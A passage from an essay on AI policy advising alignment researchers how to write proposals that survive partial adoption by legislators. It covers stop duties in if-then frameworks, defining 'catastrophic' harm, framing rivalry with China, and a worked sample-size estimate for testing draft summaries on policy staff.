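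Surveys of the public have so far provided little support for the complaint that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. The fellowship comparison could test this directly in a legislature by counting the same offices' bills on discrimination, privacy and work.

### Writing for readers who will use only part of an argument

Alignment researchers can't control what officials do with their work, but they can anticipate some of it. Officials readily adopted the limits and evaluations in the if-then proposals, but the duty to stop was the first part they dropped. In a proposal, researchers could specify the weakest version they would still support and state that a framework without a required response is a disclosure policy. Legislators could still choose disclosure, but would find it harder to present it as the original idea.

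Researchers should state the scale of harm they mean by terms like "catastrophic". Otherwise legislators will have to supply a number, and they will choose one that a court can apply and a legislature will pass. Researchers who mean the loss of human control should say so, because 50 deaths is a reasonable legal trigger for an incident report but a very poor description of that danger.

When researchers write about both catastrophe and rivalry with China, they risk readers accepting the argument about rivalry and ignoring the rest. They could say which policy follows if China cooperates, which follows if it does not, and what evidence would distinguish the two cases. Vance's answer about a pause depended on whether China would cooperate.

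Researchers can also test a draft before they publish it. They could randomly give policy staff a summary with or without the passage on China and ask which policies the summary supports. Suppose 20 per cent of readers of one version would infer that the government should loosen safety rules, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 30 per cent with the other. The formula for the cosponsorship trial gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 readers per version. A pilot with 20 or 30 staff would be too small to measure the effect, but asking them to explain the policy in their own words would reveal the most common misreadings.
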